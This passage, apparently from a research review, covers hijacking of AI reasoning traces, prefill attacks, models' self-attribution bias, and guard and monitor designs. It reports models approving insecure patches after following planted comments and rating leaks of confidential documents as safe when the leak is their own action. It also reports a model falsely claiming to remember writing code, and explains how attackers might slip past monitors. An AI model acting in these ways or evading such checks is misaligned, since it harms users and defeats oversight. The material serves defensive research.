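Warning Opus 4.5 in advance that someone else might have written some of its text also helped, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. The model overcorrected somewhat, as the share of its genuine earlier replies that it went back on rose from 1% to 12%. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that an instruction to look for mistakes hardly helped models recover from unhelpful thoughts. A model that rejects an argument for coffee only has to answer "tea", whereas their models were weaker and had to solve a difficult problem after rejecting the bad thought.

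### Why detection and resistance come apart

Detection depends mostly on the style of the inserted text, while resistance depends mostly on its content. When other models reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 disowned it rose 4.7-fold, but the model's resistance barely changed. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold, while the odds of disowning the text rose only 1.7-fold.

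A model can resist without any belief about who wrote the text. A model that strongly prefers tea will tend to return to tea as it writes, whatever came before. In 40% of the continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted, it gave its usual answer without commenting on the change. It resisted more often on questions where its preference was more stable, while its detection rate stayed flat.

The gap widened when Wang and colleagues used 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Resistance to tampered reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. Opus 4.5 dismissed the inserted positions as loaded questions or its own overthinking, and essentially never as text from someone else. A high recovery rate in a safety experiment is therefore not evidence that the model detected the tampering.

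The email assistant can't rely on either cue. It probably has no firm preference about who receives a price list, so its habits won't counteract the inserted text. Style would help only against a careless attacker, because when the inserted text imitated samples of Opus 4.5's ordinary answers, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero in the other two places.

### Formatting and success as misleading clues

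Some of the apparent recognition comes from the test set-up. Outsiders can't edit closed models' hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues imitated it with a visible reasoning tag in the answer. In 97% of its explanations for disowning inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 cited an unusual structure, chiefly that tag. The 95% detection rate may therefore not apply to tampering with real hidden reasoning.

However, the tag is probably not the full explanation. The published examples of genuine responses contain the same tag, and a balanced accuracy of 96% means that the model misclassified at most 8% of genuine responses as not its own. Its stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

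Longer agent transcripts contained a clearer case of a misleading clue. The evaluation software had added tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The tested models received these tags, but researchers could not see them in the normal transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence of tampering. Removing them changed its attribution rate by 24 points on chat transcripts and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding tasks.

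GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Shown a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process. Opus 4.6 instead disowned most of its own successful work, as well as most of other models'. A self-monitor biased toward claiming successful work would be least likely to flag a hijack that ran smoothly.

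To remove such differences, Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant reply replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced reply a higher tampering score than an original one 80% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models just to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, so a defense that relies on this ability has to ask the model to check for tampering.

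### Disowning harmful answers

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied models after an attack had succeeded. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful prompts. They prefilled the opening of each answer, let the model finish it, and then asked the model whether the answer was intended or accidental. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, models described the answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average.

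That number is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that calls everything an accident would score a perfect 0%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model claimed its ordinary answers, and defined the recognition gap as

$$\Delta = P(\text{claims answer} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claims answer} \mid \text{prefill}).$$

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 points, but still labelled 12.7% of its prefilled answers as its own. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

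The models' answers depended on which question they were asked. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B almost always answered no, with or without a prefill, so their gaps were zero. Qwen3-14B could therefore answer that it had not meant a response and also that nobody had interfered with it. The two answers are compatible if the model treats the response as its own mistake, much as Opus 4.5 did on the ethics questions. But a security team that asked only about tampering could not use the answers to detect a prefill.

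Even a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognises foreign text. The model typically refused without the prefill and complied when given it, so it could tell the two answers apart just by noticing that one was harmful. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues tried harmless prefills on unrelated subjects. The gap on two Qwen models fell from 22 and 42 points to within one point of zero. Two Gemma models kept a gap at least as large as with harmful prefills, so they seem to respond to something besides harm.

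### The link to refusal

The reasons models gave for disowning an answer suggest that the models relied on their safety training. Llama models most often cited policy, and Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety protocols. Qwen models usually just said they hadn't intended the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the recognition gap depends on the refusal direction by editing six models so that their hidden states could no longer represent it. The gap fell to within six points of zero in all six. As a control, they removed random directions instead. This also closed part of the gap on the four smaller models, and on Qwen3-14B it closed about as much as removing the refusal direction did, so the refusal direction is not the only factor. Gemma 3 27B gave the clearest evidence that the refusal direction matters. Its gap stayed near its original level when random directions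 were removed (17.6 points on average) but fell to 2.4 points when the refusal direction was removed.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, long harmless reasoning weakened the refusal signal. An attack that does this would probably also make a model less likely to disown its answer afterwards.

The researchers then tried to train better self-reports by rewarding nine models for claiming their ordinary answers and disowning prefilled ones, using three training methods. Every model with at least 8 billion parameters improved on the question used in training, mainly because it claimed more of its ordinary answers. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering.

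Training also made most models easier to attack. The success rate of prefill attacks rose by up to 28.6 points, and only Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate under all three methods. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happened because the same weights produce the self-report and the original answer. The reward applied only to the self-report, but adjusting the weights that process the harmful text also changed how the model continues such text. RECAP and Self-ReSET instead reward the model for ending in a safe answer. Developers who train self-reports should at least add that reward, and measure attack success as well as the reports' accuracy.

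### How a model decides whether it meant an output

Nguyen and colleagues took their question about intention from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

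In the next version, Lindsey added the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's hidden states before the forced word. The model then tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the same pattern later, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depends partly on what it was representing before the word appeared, not only on whether the word looks odd.

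This ability is fairly narrow. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model's layers. Another form of introspection, in which the model reports that someone has added a concept to its hidden states, worked best about two thirds of the way through. Even at that depth, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in the open model Llama 3.1 70B. For example, they asked it to write about a food of its choice and prefilled an opening about haggis. The model could often report that someone had prefilled its answer. They then replaced its stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request specifically for haggis. In four of the five subject areas tested, the probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 1%, and in the fifth it fell to 16%. The reverse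 swap made the model report a prefill in answers it had written freely.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. So the model seems to compare the answer with its earlier plan only when someone asks. A simpler reading is that the stored vectors represent the request as well as any plan. After the swap, the model may treat haggis as the topic of the request, and so judge an answer about haggis to be one it would have written.

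On either reading, the comparison detects text that doesn't match what the model was about to do. A prefill that agrees to a harmful request fits the request but not the refusal the model would normally have planned, which may be why self-reports depend so much on refusal. When an attacker's prompt leads the model to write the bad reasoning itself, the text matches the plan, so the comparison doesn't detect it.

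### A signal that models do not report

Models also react differently to text they didn't write, even when they don't mention it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured five models' entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, as each read its own answers and the others'. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It appeared only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

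As part of the mechanism, Llama 3.1 70B represents how surprising each incoming token was given its own prediction. Pushing this representation towards higher surprise made the model less certain about what came next. The explicit verdict depends on other representations. When the researchers kept only the part of their swap that lay among the surprise and entropy representations, the verdict did not change, and the rest of the swap reproduced the whole effect.

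A probe might therefore detect inserted text that the model fails to report. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest using the signal as a defense against prefill attacks, but their prompts were short and simple. An email assistant constantly reads messages, files and tool outputs that it didn't write, and nobody knows how the signal behaves when the model's own text alternates so often with text from other sources.

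### The same action in two places

A model that can recognise its own text may judge it more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by keeping an action the same and changing where it appeared. In the fresh-context version, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn version, it appeared as the model's earlier reply, and a user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the action and rated it within one reply.

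One experiment used code patches for real software bugs, where the project's own tests show which patches work. The study used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

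| Who judged GPT-5's patches | Fresh context | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The ratings put one pair in a hundred in the wrong order at 0.99 and eleven at 0.89, although the judge and the patches are the same. The decline happened mainly because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same patches almost perfectly even when they appeared in its own turn, so the position of the text alone can't explain GPT-5's decline.

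This comparison between two judges would be weak evidence on its own, but the researchers repeated it across many pairs of models. The inflation was generally largest when a model rated its own work, and was weaker, and often absent, when the model rated another model's work in the same format.

### Approving the results of a hijack

Another experiment is closer to a hijacked trace. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in software projects that encouraged insecure code, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. They then asked the same model whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve it when the patch appeared as its own work. A self-monitor in this position would be the last check on the patch, after the model had already followed the planted instruction.

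Risk ratings changed most in a simulation where an assistant with access to company email could forward confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. The price-list case is milder, but the assistant would be making the same kind of judgement about the same kind of act.

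Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it judged the security of its code did not consistently reduce its bias. In a fresh context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Telling a self-monitor that someone else wrote the text is therefore unlikely to remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues report that moving the text into a new conversation does remove it, but the system then has to process the text again instead of reusing the KV cache.

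These results also suggest that self-monitors may miss more in use than they did in earlier tests. A developer who tunes a monitor on a fixed set of examples usually uses text from another source, on which self-attribution bias is small. However, in the attacks by Zhang and colleagues where the model had written the harmful text itself, the self-examination prompt worked very well on three models. The bias may therefore matter less for blatantly harmful text than for a subtle security flaw.

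Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and mostly simple prompts, so the size of the bias in a long agent run is unknown. The bias also extends to text the model did not generate. In computer-use scenarios written in advance, models rated risky actions as safer when the actions appeared in their own turn.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related problem even with errors that the models hadn't written. Tsui placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own turn and measured how often the model reached the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is

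$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A value of 0% means that a model corrects an error equally often in its own turn and in the user's, and 100% means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average across 14 open models without reasoning traces was 64.5%. The errors included very simple ones, such as a sum that was off by one, which the models readily corrected when they appeared in a user's message.

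Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models were therefore able to correct the error but didn't start checking for it. Tsui attributes this to training data, because typical examples of assistant answers contain almost no self-corrections, while data from reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%.

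Tsui also looked for a cause in the hidden states of two small models. The average difference between the hidden states for an error in the model's turn and for the same error in a user's message gave a direction that represents whose turn it is. Shifting the hidden states towards the user's side made the models correct more errors in their own turn. The word "Wait" hardly moved the states along this direction, so it must work in some other way, and a system may therefore have two ways to get a model to recheck its text.

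In reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. This fits the strong recovery that von Recum and colleagues found in mathematics. But it doesn't show that reasoning models would question a planted permission, because Tsui's main tests used mathematics, where the model can check a step by recalculating it.

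*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) examines why generating a token would suppress a model's ability to detect an error in it. This premise goes beyond Tsui's main result, in which the models had not generated the errors, and Tsui's claim is limited to the text's position in the conversation. The evidence is weaker for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these when they appeared in a user's message, and may have been unable to recognise the rest anywhere.

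### The inserted opening and the model's continuation

A hijacked trace usually contains both inserted text and the model's own writing. For example, someone inserts the claim that an email assistant is allowed to forward a price list, and the assistant then writes a plan for attaching the file. None of the experiments described here had a model judge those two parts separately.

Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias towards leniency was strongest for text it had generated itself and often disappeared for text from elsewhere. If the same holds within a single trace, the model may judge an inserted opening fairly but be too lenient towards its own continuation. This is an inference from separate experiments.

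If it is correct, the timing of a check matters more than the delay formulas suggest. A self-monitor that runs just after the insertion would mostly judge someone else's text, while one that runs 500 tokens later would judge the plan that the model has built on that text and that leads to the email. If an attacker imitates the model's style, the model might also fail to recognise the insertion as foreign and judge it as leniently as its own work. The bias would apply in full to attacks such as Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, where the model writes every token of the trace.

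Two results raise doubts about whether models judge inserted text fairly. Tsui's models failed to correct errors inserted into their own turn, which looks like leniency towards foreign text, but nobody had asked them to check. The models in the self-attribution experiments were explicitly asked for a rating, so the two findings are compatible if a model seldom questions inserted text unprompted but rates it fairly on request. The computer-use scenarios are harder to reconcile, because there the models were too lenient even when asked to rate the actions.

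The continuation may also be less familiar to the model than its ordinary output. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models became less certain after a prefill that departed from their plan. If the bias depends on a model recognising its own text, that uncertainty could weaken it.

A direct test would use traces with an opening and a continuation, and vary the author of each part. An open-weight reasoning model would rate the risk of each part twice, once with the trace in its own turn and once with the same complete trace in a fresh context. Its leniency towards a part is

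$$\ell = \text{risk rating in a fresh context} - \text{risk rating in its own turn}.$$

The inference predicts the following pattern.

| Opening written by | Continuation written by | Leniency towards opening | Leniency towards continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another source | The model | Low | High |
| The model | Another source | High | Low |
| The model | The model | High | High |
| Another source | Another source | Low | Low |

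The first row is the ordinary hijack. It can't show on its own whether authorship matters, because a model might be lenient towards whatever it read last. The second row can, because the model would be lenient towards the opening if authorship matters and towards the continuation if only position matters.

The researchers would need to match the parts for actual risk and include harmless traces to calculate an AUROC as well as an average shift. They should also add openings that imitate the model's style. If the model judged these as leniently as its own openings, familiarity would be enough to produce the bias, and a self-monitor would be weakest against attackers who had studied the model most closely.

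## Experiments with a separate monitor in place of self-checking

A self-monitor shares the generator's context and may judge the generator's text too leniently, so self-monitoring is worth using only if it is more accurate than a separate monitor or uses fewer resources.

### A second model that checks each step

The Reasoning Safety Monitor, the parallel checker in Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Content Safety*, is an ordinary language model (Gemini 3 Flash by default) with a detailed prompt and no extra training. The software splits the trace into steps at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if there is none. For each step, the monitor receives the original problem and all the steps so far. It returns a verdict, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty words and a short explanation. The software halts generation at the first fault.

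The monitor also has to classify the fault as one of six types: misreading the task, invalid logic, a calculation error, looping, drifting from the goal, or jumping to a conclusion without reasoning. Its prompt includes an instruction not to flag guesses or questions, because a reasoning model often tries ideas that it later drops.

To check that six types were enough, the researchers collected 2,429 faulty traces. Of these, 1,069 contained ordinary mistakes on code, logic and arithmetic problems, and 1,360 came from four attacks, two meant to cause wrong answers and two meant to waste computation. Three annotators marked the first faulty step in each trace and never needed the "other" option. The attacks left distinctive patterns. For instance, about 92% of the traces drifted from the goal when an attacker had poisoned the worked examples in the prompt.

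On a sample of 600 traces, the monitor located the first faulty step 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative, a model trained to score steps in mathematics. Much of this accuracy depends on the list of faults in the prompt. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 59%, although Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's fell by less than two points.

All the traces in the collection were faulty, so false alarms had to be measured on other data. The monitor wrongly interrupted 2.07% of correct traces on the mathematics benchmark ProcessBench and 5.75% on BIG-Bench Mistake. The false alarm rate of the model trained on mathematics rose much more sharply, from 3.63% on ProcessBench to 41.09% on BIG-Bench Mistake.

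The researchers also ran the monitor during two hijacking attacks on 200 school mathematics questions. Without the monitor, poisoned examples led DeepSeek-V3.2 to a wrong answer 89% of the time. With it, that attack succeeded on one question (0.5%), and the other three combinations of attack and model never succeeded. A sample of 200 can't rule out a true rate of around 2%. A halt counts as a successful defense here, even though the user gets no answer.

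### Sound reasoning toward a harmful goal

The monitor's definition of unsafe reasoning leaves out harmful aims, so a trace that accepts a dangerous request and plans how to carry it out without errors would pass all six checks. The hijacking result therefore applies to attacks that aim for wrong answers, where the monitor can often redo the calculation, but not to most attacks that elicit harmful ones.

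The email assistant's case falls between the two. The planted claim of permission is an unsupported step, which would probably count as invalid logic. The monitor located invalid logic in 77% of cases, its lowest rate for any type of fault. It would also need to see the user's request and notice that the permission was missing, which is harder than finding a wrong sum.

### Guards that label every token

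A guard model is a classifier trained to recognise harmful content. Older guards judge a finished answer, whereas a streaming guard scores each token as it arrives. A leading open example is Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in three sizes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how it labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe, and raises an alarm after two tokens in a row that it hasn't labelled safe.

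Training such a guard requires knowing where the harm in a text begins, which takes a lot of work to mark by hand. The Qwen team automated this in two stages. For each position in a harmful text, several language models wrote continuations, and the position became a candidate if at least 85% of the completed texts were not safe. A large model then judged whether the text up to that point was unsafe, without guessing what might follow. The team labeled the first position that met both conditions as the start of the harm.

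The first stage resembles the forecast $r_t$ with a threshold of 0.85, but the second removes positions where harm is only likely, so the guard learns to detect harm that is already in the text. If someone inserts a thought that is harmless in itself but makes a harmful answer almost certain, this procedure labels the thought safe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that forecasts harm, which would suit hijacked traces better.

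Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies reasoning text nearly as well as ordinary answers. Its F1 score on annotated output from reasoning models was between 81.6 and 85.4, depending on model size, compared with 84.5 to 86.0 on ordinary answers from BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the prompts. The 4-billion-parameter version scored highest on both, so larger versions did not always do better.

The guard's timing suffered more on reasoning traces. In about 86% of 813 unsafe answers without reasoning, the guard first raised an alarm in the sentence that human annotators had marked. In about 67% of 569 samples with reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens. The report attributes the difficulty to the informal and unstructured style of reasoning traces. A delay of 128 tokens does little damage if the software is holding the answer back, but the email assistant could send a file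 in that time.

Alarms can also come too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses and found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to interrupt before that point, which they attribute to a reliance on alarming keywords. Stopping early helps when the text does turn harmful, but a guard that reacts to keywords will also interrupt a trace that discusses a danger before refusing.

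The paper's own guard uses features from inside an existing guard model and needs no token labels. Its average F1 on responses was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best competing streaming guard, but nearly all of that lead came from one of three datasets. On the other two, it was 3.4 points behind and 0.2 points ahead.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences and reports catching 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, with false alarms on 7.41% of safe ones. This result is relevant to answers that are harmful from the start, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would catch a hijack that begins thousands of tokens into a trace.

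### Exact checks on robot plans

Some tasks allow a separate monitor that makes no errors of judgement. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that plan for robots. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction, the system pauses it. A copy of the model writes out the plan implied by the reasoning so far, and a conventional program, the validator, checks that plan step by step. The system then discards the copy.

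The researchers first used this only to observe. In one planning domain, Miconic, the 32-billion-parameter model failed on 32 of 100 problems, and in 27 of those failures (84.4%) the trace had contained a valid plan that the model later abandoned. That share was unusually high. Across all five domains it was 33.7%, and in two of them it was zero.

The models were also poor at detecting their own unsafe plans. At each of three model sizes, fewer than 37% of unsafe intermediate plans led to a revision at the next check, although nobody had tampered with the reasoning.

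SafeInferCom intervenes based on the validator's verdict. It stops as soon as a plan is valid, lets a safe but incomplete plan continue, and adds an error message to the context after an unsafe one. If the same error appears at three checks in a row, it prompts the model to reconsider the whole plan.

| Method | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
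| Stop at a valid plan, no feedback | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |

The figures are shares of problems solved. Precise feedback helped the 14B model most, while the 7B model mostly couldn't use it. A conventional planning program solved every problem, so the experiment is more useful for studying intervention than for planning these tasks.

Exact checking works here because the robot has a fixed list of actions, each with written conditions and effects, and the validator is given the starting state and the goal. The validator can therefore simulate a plan and detect errors such as trying to move a block with another block on top. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee covers only what is in the written specification. If the specification leaves out a hazard, the validator will approve a dangerous plan.

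Nobody has a specification for harm in general. The same paragraph about a poison may belong in a toxicology lesson or a murder plan, and its effects depend on what a reader does next. Parts of a task can still be specified. For example, code can check which file an email assistant attaches and who receives it, but not whether the assistant has disclosed confidential prices in different words in the body of its reply.

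Driving is an intermediate case because the scene limits what counts as correct reasoning, but no program can check that reasoning exactly. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict whether a driving model's reasoning would turn out correct, based on the camera images and an unfinished trace. Without access to the driving model's hidden states, it caught 86.4% of faulty traces and wrongly flagged 10.3% of sound ones. Using the predictions to steer the reasoning raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0% and reduced collisions by 30.4% on a difficult subset of scenes.

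The same method improved the reasoning of a robot-arm model, but task success barely changed because the arm's movements depended little on the written reasoning. Any monitor that reads or repairs a trace can prevent harm only to the extent that the trace influences the action.

### A direct comparison on one small model

Most published figures for self-monitors and separate monitors come from different models and texts. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) provide a rare direct comparison in *Run One, Get Two*. They attached three checks to the same generator, Qwen3-0.6B, and ran them on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe answers. The first was the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is the same size as the generator. The second was SingProbe, a probe on the generator's hidden states. The third was their own method, ToRA, which runs a modified copy of the generator's upper layers alongside the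 original and shares its weights and KV cache.

| Check | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Extra time per token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 1.6% | 6.3 MiB |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 3.5% | 9.3 MiB |

The time figures are for a context of about 2,000 tokens and the memory figures for about 8,000. The separate guard detected about 13 percentage points more than the probe but nearly doubled the time per token. ToRA came within 1.5 points of the guard, with overhead close to the probe's. However, ToRA's result isn't fully independent evidence for self-monitoring, because ToRA learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels.

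By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found their probe more accurate than separate guards when they tested Any-Depth Alignment. In the test with 500 harmful tokens, the probe on Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, while Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 95.6% to 99.6% of cases and Llama Guard 4 caught 91.0% to 94.9%, depending on the dataset. The two guards, at 8.6% and 1.3%, also raised more false alarms on XSTest than the probe did.

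These results don't support a single ranking. SingProbe reads the answer's tokens, while the Any-Depth Alignment probe reads an inserted assistant header, where the signal is much clearer. The generators differ fifteenfold in size. Zhang and colleagues took their harmful text from long answers by a model trained to comply, while the Qwen team drew its samples from public datasets. Neither experiment used hijacked reasoning. Zibakhsh and colleagues turned off the generator's reasoning and fed it prepared answers, so their figures don't measure how well a model's states reveal harm in text it wrote itself.

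### Cost depends on the size of the generator

The 86% delay comes largely from pairing two models of equal size. Generating each token mostly involves reading the model's weights from memory, so the time a guard adds depends on its size. A 0.6-billion-parameter guard would add roughly 2% to the generation time of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same hardware. It would also take up only 2 GiB of memory, compared with 64 GB for the larger model's weights at two bytes per weight. The argument that self-monitoring saves time and memory is therefore strongest for small models on personal devices and weak for the large models that companies host.

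The delay a guard adds also depends on whether it keeps its own KV cache. Zhang and colleagues measured guards that reread the entire text at every check. For a 10,000-token response, one check took nearly 500 milliseconds and used 938 MB, compared with about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 MB for their probe. A streaming guard keeps its cache, so it reads each new token once and avoids most of that delay.

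The Reasoning Safety Monitor rereads all the earlier steps at each check, but it runs in parallel with the model it monitors. In one attack test, it increased the total waiting time by 4%. On ordinary mathematics questions, waiting time fell by 14%, possibly because the monitor cut some traces short. These figures do not measure the monitor's computation, which grows steeply with the length of the trace unless the provider caches the earlier steps.

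Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between typical and worst cases. SafeInferCom left the 32B model's average time almost unchanged, at 130 seconds instead of 132, because stopping early saved about as much time as the checks added. The slowest 5% of problems, however, took at least 357 seconds instead of 276.

### Context, hidden states and capability

Access to the hidden states can help a self-monitor even when it works in words. Xu and colleagues had a copy of the planning model and GPT-4o each extract plans from the same 128 unfinished traces. The copy agreed with human annotators 87.5% of the time and GPT-4o 62.5%. GPT-4o often disagreed with the annotators because it completed the plan with actions that weren't in the trace. The traces came from only ten problems, but the result suggests that an outside monitor may judge a tidier version of the reasoning than the model produced.

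A separate monitor has an advantage over self-checking because the designer can choose what it sees. The Reasoning Safety Monitor needs the problem and the steps, but not the worked examples that an attacker might have poisoned. It still reads the hijacked steps, so a persuasive false argument may mislead it too. Using a different model also doesn't make the monitor fully independent, since Gorbett and colleagues found only slightly fewer shared errors between models from different families.

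Either a self-monitor or a separate monitor can be more capable. A self-monitor improves whenever developers improve the generator, whereas a small separate monitor may fail to follow the reasoning of a much larger model. But an operator can pair a weak generator with a strong monitor, or use a specialist monitor. For example, the validator in SafeInferCom can't understand language, but it judges plans much better than the model that writes them.

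### The same model in a fresh context

A middle option is to have the same model review the work in a new conversation. This removes the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured and requires no second model. However, the reviewing copy cannot access the original hidden states, and it still has the same weights as the copy it reviews.

The benefit may be small for ordinary errors. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews by the same model scored an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, which is not a significant difference. Song's earlier report, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had found an advantage for fresh sessions, but the later analysis excluded one run because its records might not have been genuine model output.

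This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Khullar and colleagues. The planted errors weren't the model's own choices, and models are less lenient towards text from elsewhere. The fresh reviewer also had less information, since it received the finished work without the original request.

One fresh review plus one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the same model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

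When a trace has been hijacked, what the fresh copy is given to read probably matters more than the new conversation. If it receives the whole trace, it also receives the planted permission, though as text to examine and not as its own conclusion. The email assistant's system could instead give it only the user's request and the proposed email, with the attachment listed. That input would show a request for a summary and a reply, and a confidential file that nobody had asked to send. This check should also take little compute, because it reads a few hundred tokens instead of the whole trace. It can't run until there is an email to inspect, but that is early enough if the software holds the email back. Neither Song nor Khullar and colleagues tested this arrangement on hijacked reasoning.

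### Using both kinds of monitor

*PGuard* (2026) describes a two-tier design in which a classifier on the model's own hidden states scores all traffic, and a separate guard reasons about only the text that the classifier flags. The detection rates from Zibakhsh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose SingProbe flags a response first, Qwen3Guard-Stream has to confirm it, both run at a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. The pair would detect $0.718 \times 0.847 \approx 61\%$ of unsafe responses and raise false alarms on $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of safe ones. The guard alone detects the same share at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the pair would raise a quarter as many false alarms and would need to run the guard on only 5% of safe responses.

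The actual reduction would be smaller, because both monitors will tend to flag the same harmless text. The second monitor also can't recover anything the first one misses. For hijacked traces, it would make sense to set the first monitor to be oversensitive and use the second to remove false alarms.

*FreoStream* (2026) lets the model keep generating after a first alarm while a second, slower verifier runs in parallel, and stops generation only if the verifier agrees. Users don't have to wait at every false alarm, but an agent's actions would have to wait for every pending check.

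## Evidence from deployed systems: blocking tampering at the interface

A company that hosts a model can try to keep foreign text out of the reasoning trace, rather than rely on a monitor to notice that the trace has gone wrong. It can do this because customers reach the model only through its API. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict what a customer can send back as the model's reasoning, though none of them presents this mainly as a defense against hijacking.

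### The removal of prefill from Claude

As late as November 2025, Anthropic recommended that customers use prefill, which let them write the opening of Claude's answer. It called prefill a "powerful technique" and said a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve a response. Even then, prefill didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude wrote a reasoning trace before answering.

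Anthropic removed prefill with Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model dates from February, so prefill went from recommended to unavailable within about three months. Anthropic listed the removal as a breaking change in its notice to developers and suggested replacements, such as structured outputs, which make an answer follow a fixed format. It gave no reason for the removal there. Security may have been a reason, given how well prefill attacks work, but Anthropic may also have removed prefill because it had never worked with reasoning.

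### How a signature settles authorship

Claude's reasoning reaches the customer's software in a thinking block. The readable part is either empty or a summary written by a different model. The block also has a signature, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The software returns the block with its next request, and Anthropic uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it. If the readable part was empty, the server rebuilds the reasoning from the signature and ignores any text added there.

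Anthropic tells customers to treat the signature as opaque, but a standard way to build such a check is a message authentication code. The server has a secret key $K$. When the model produces reasoning $s$ after the context $c$, the server computes a tag

$$t = \text{MAC}_K(c, s)$$

and sends it along with the reasoning. When the reasoning comes back, the server computes the tag again and compares the two. Someone without the key can only guess, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$.

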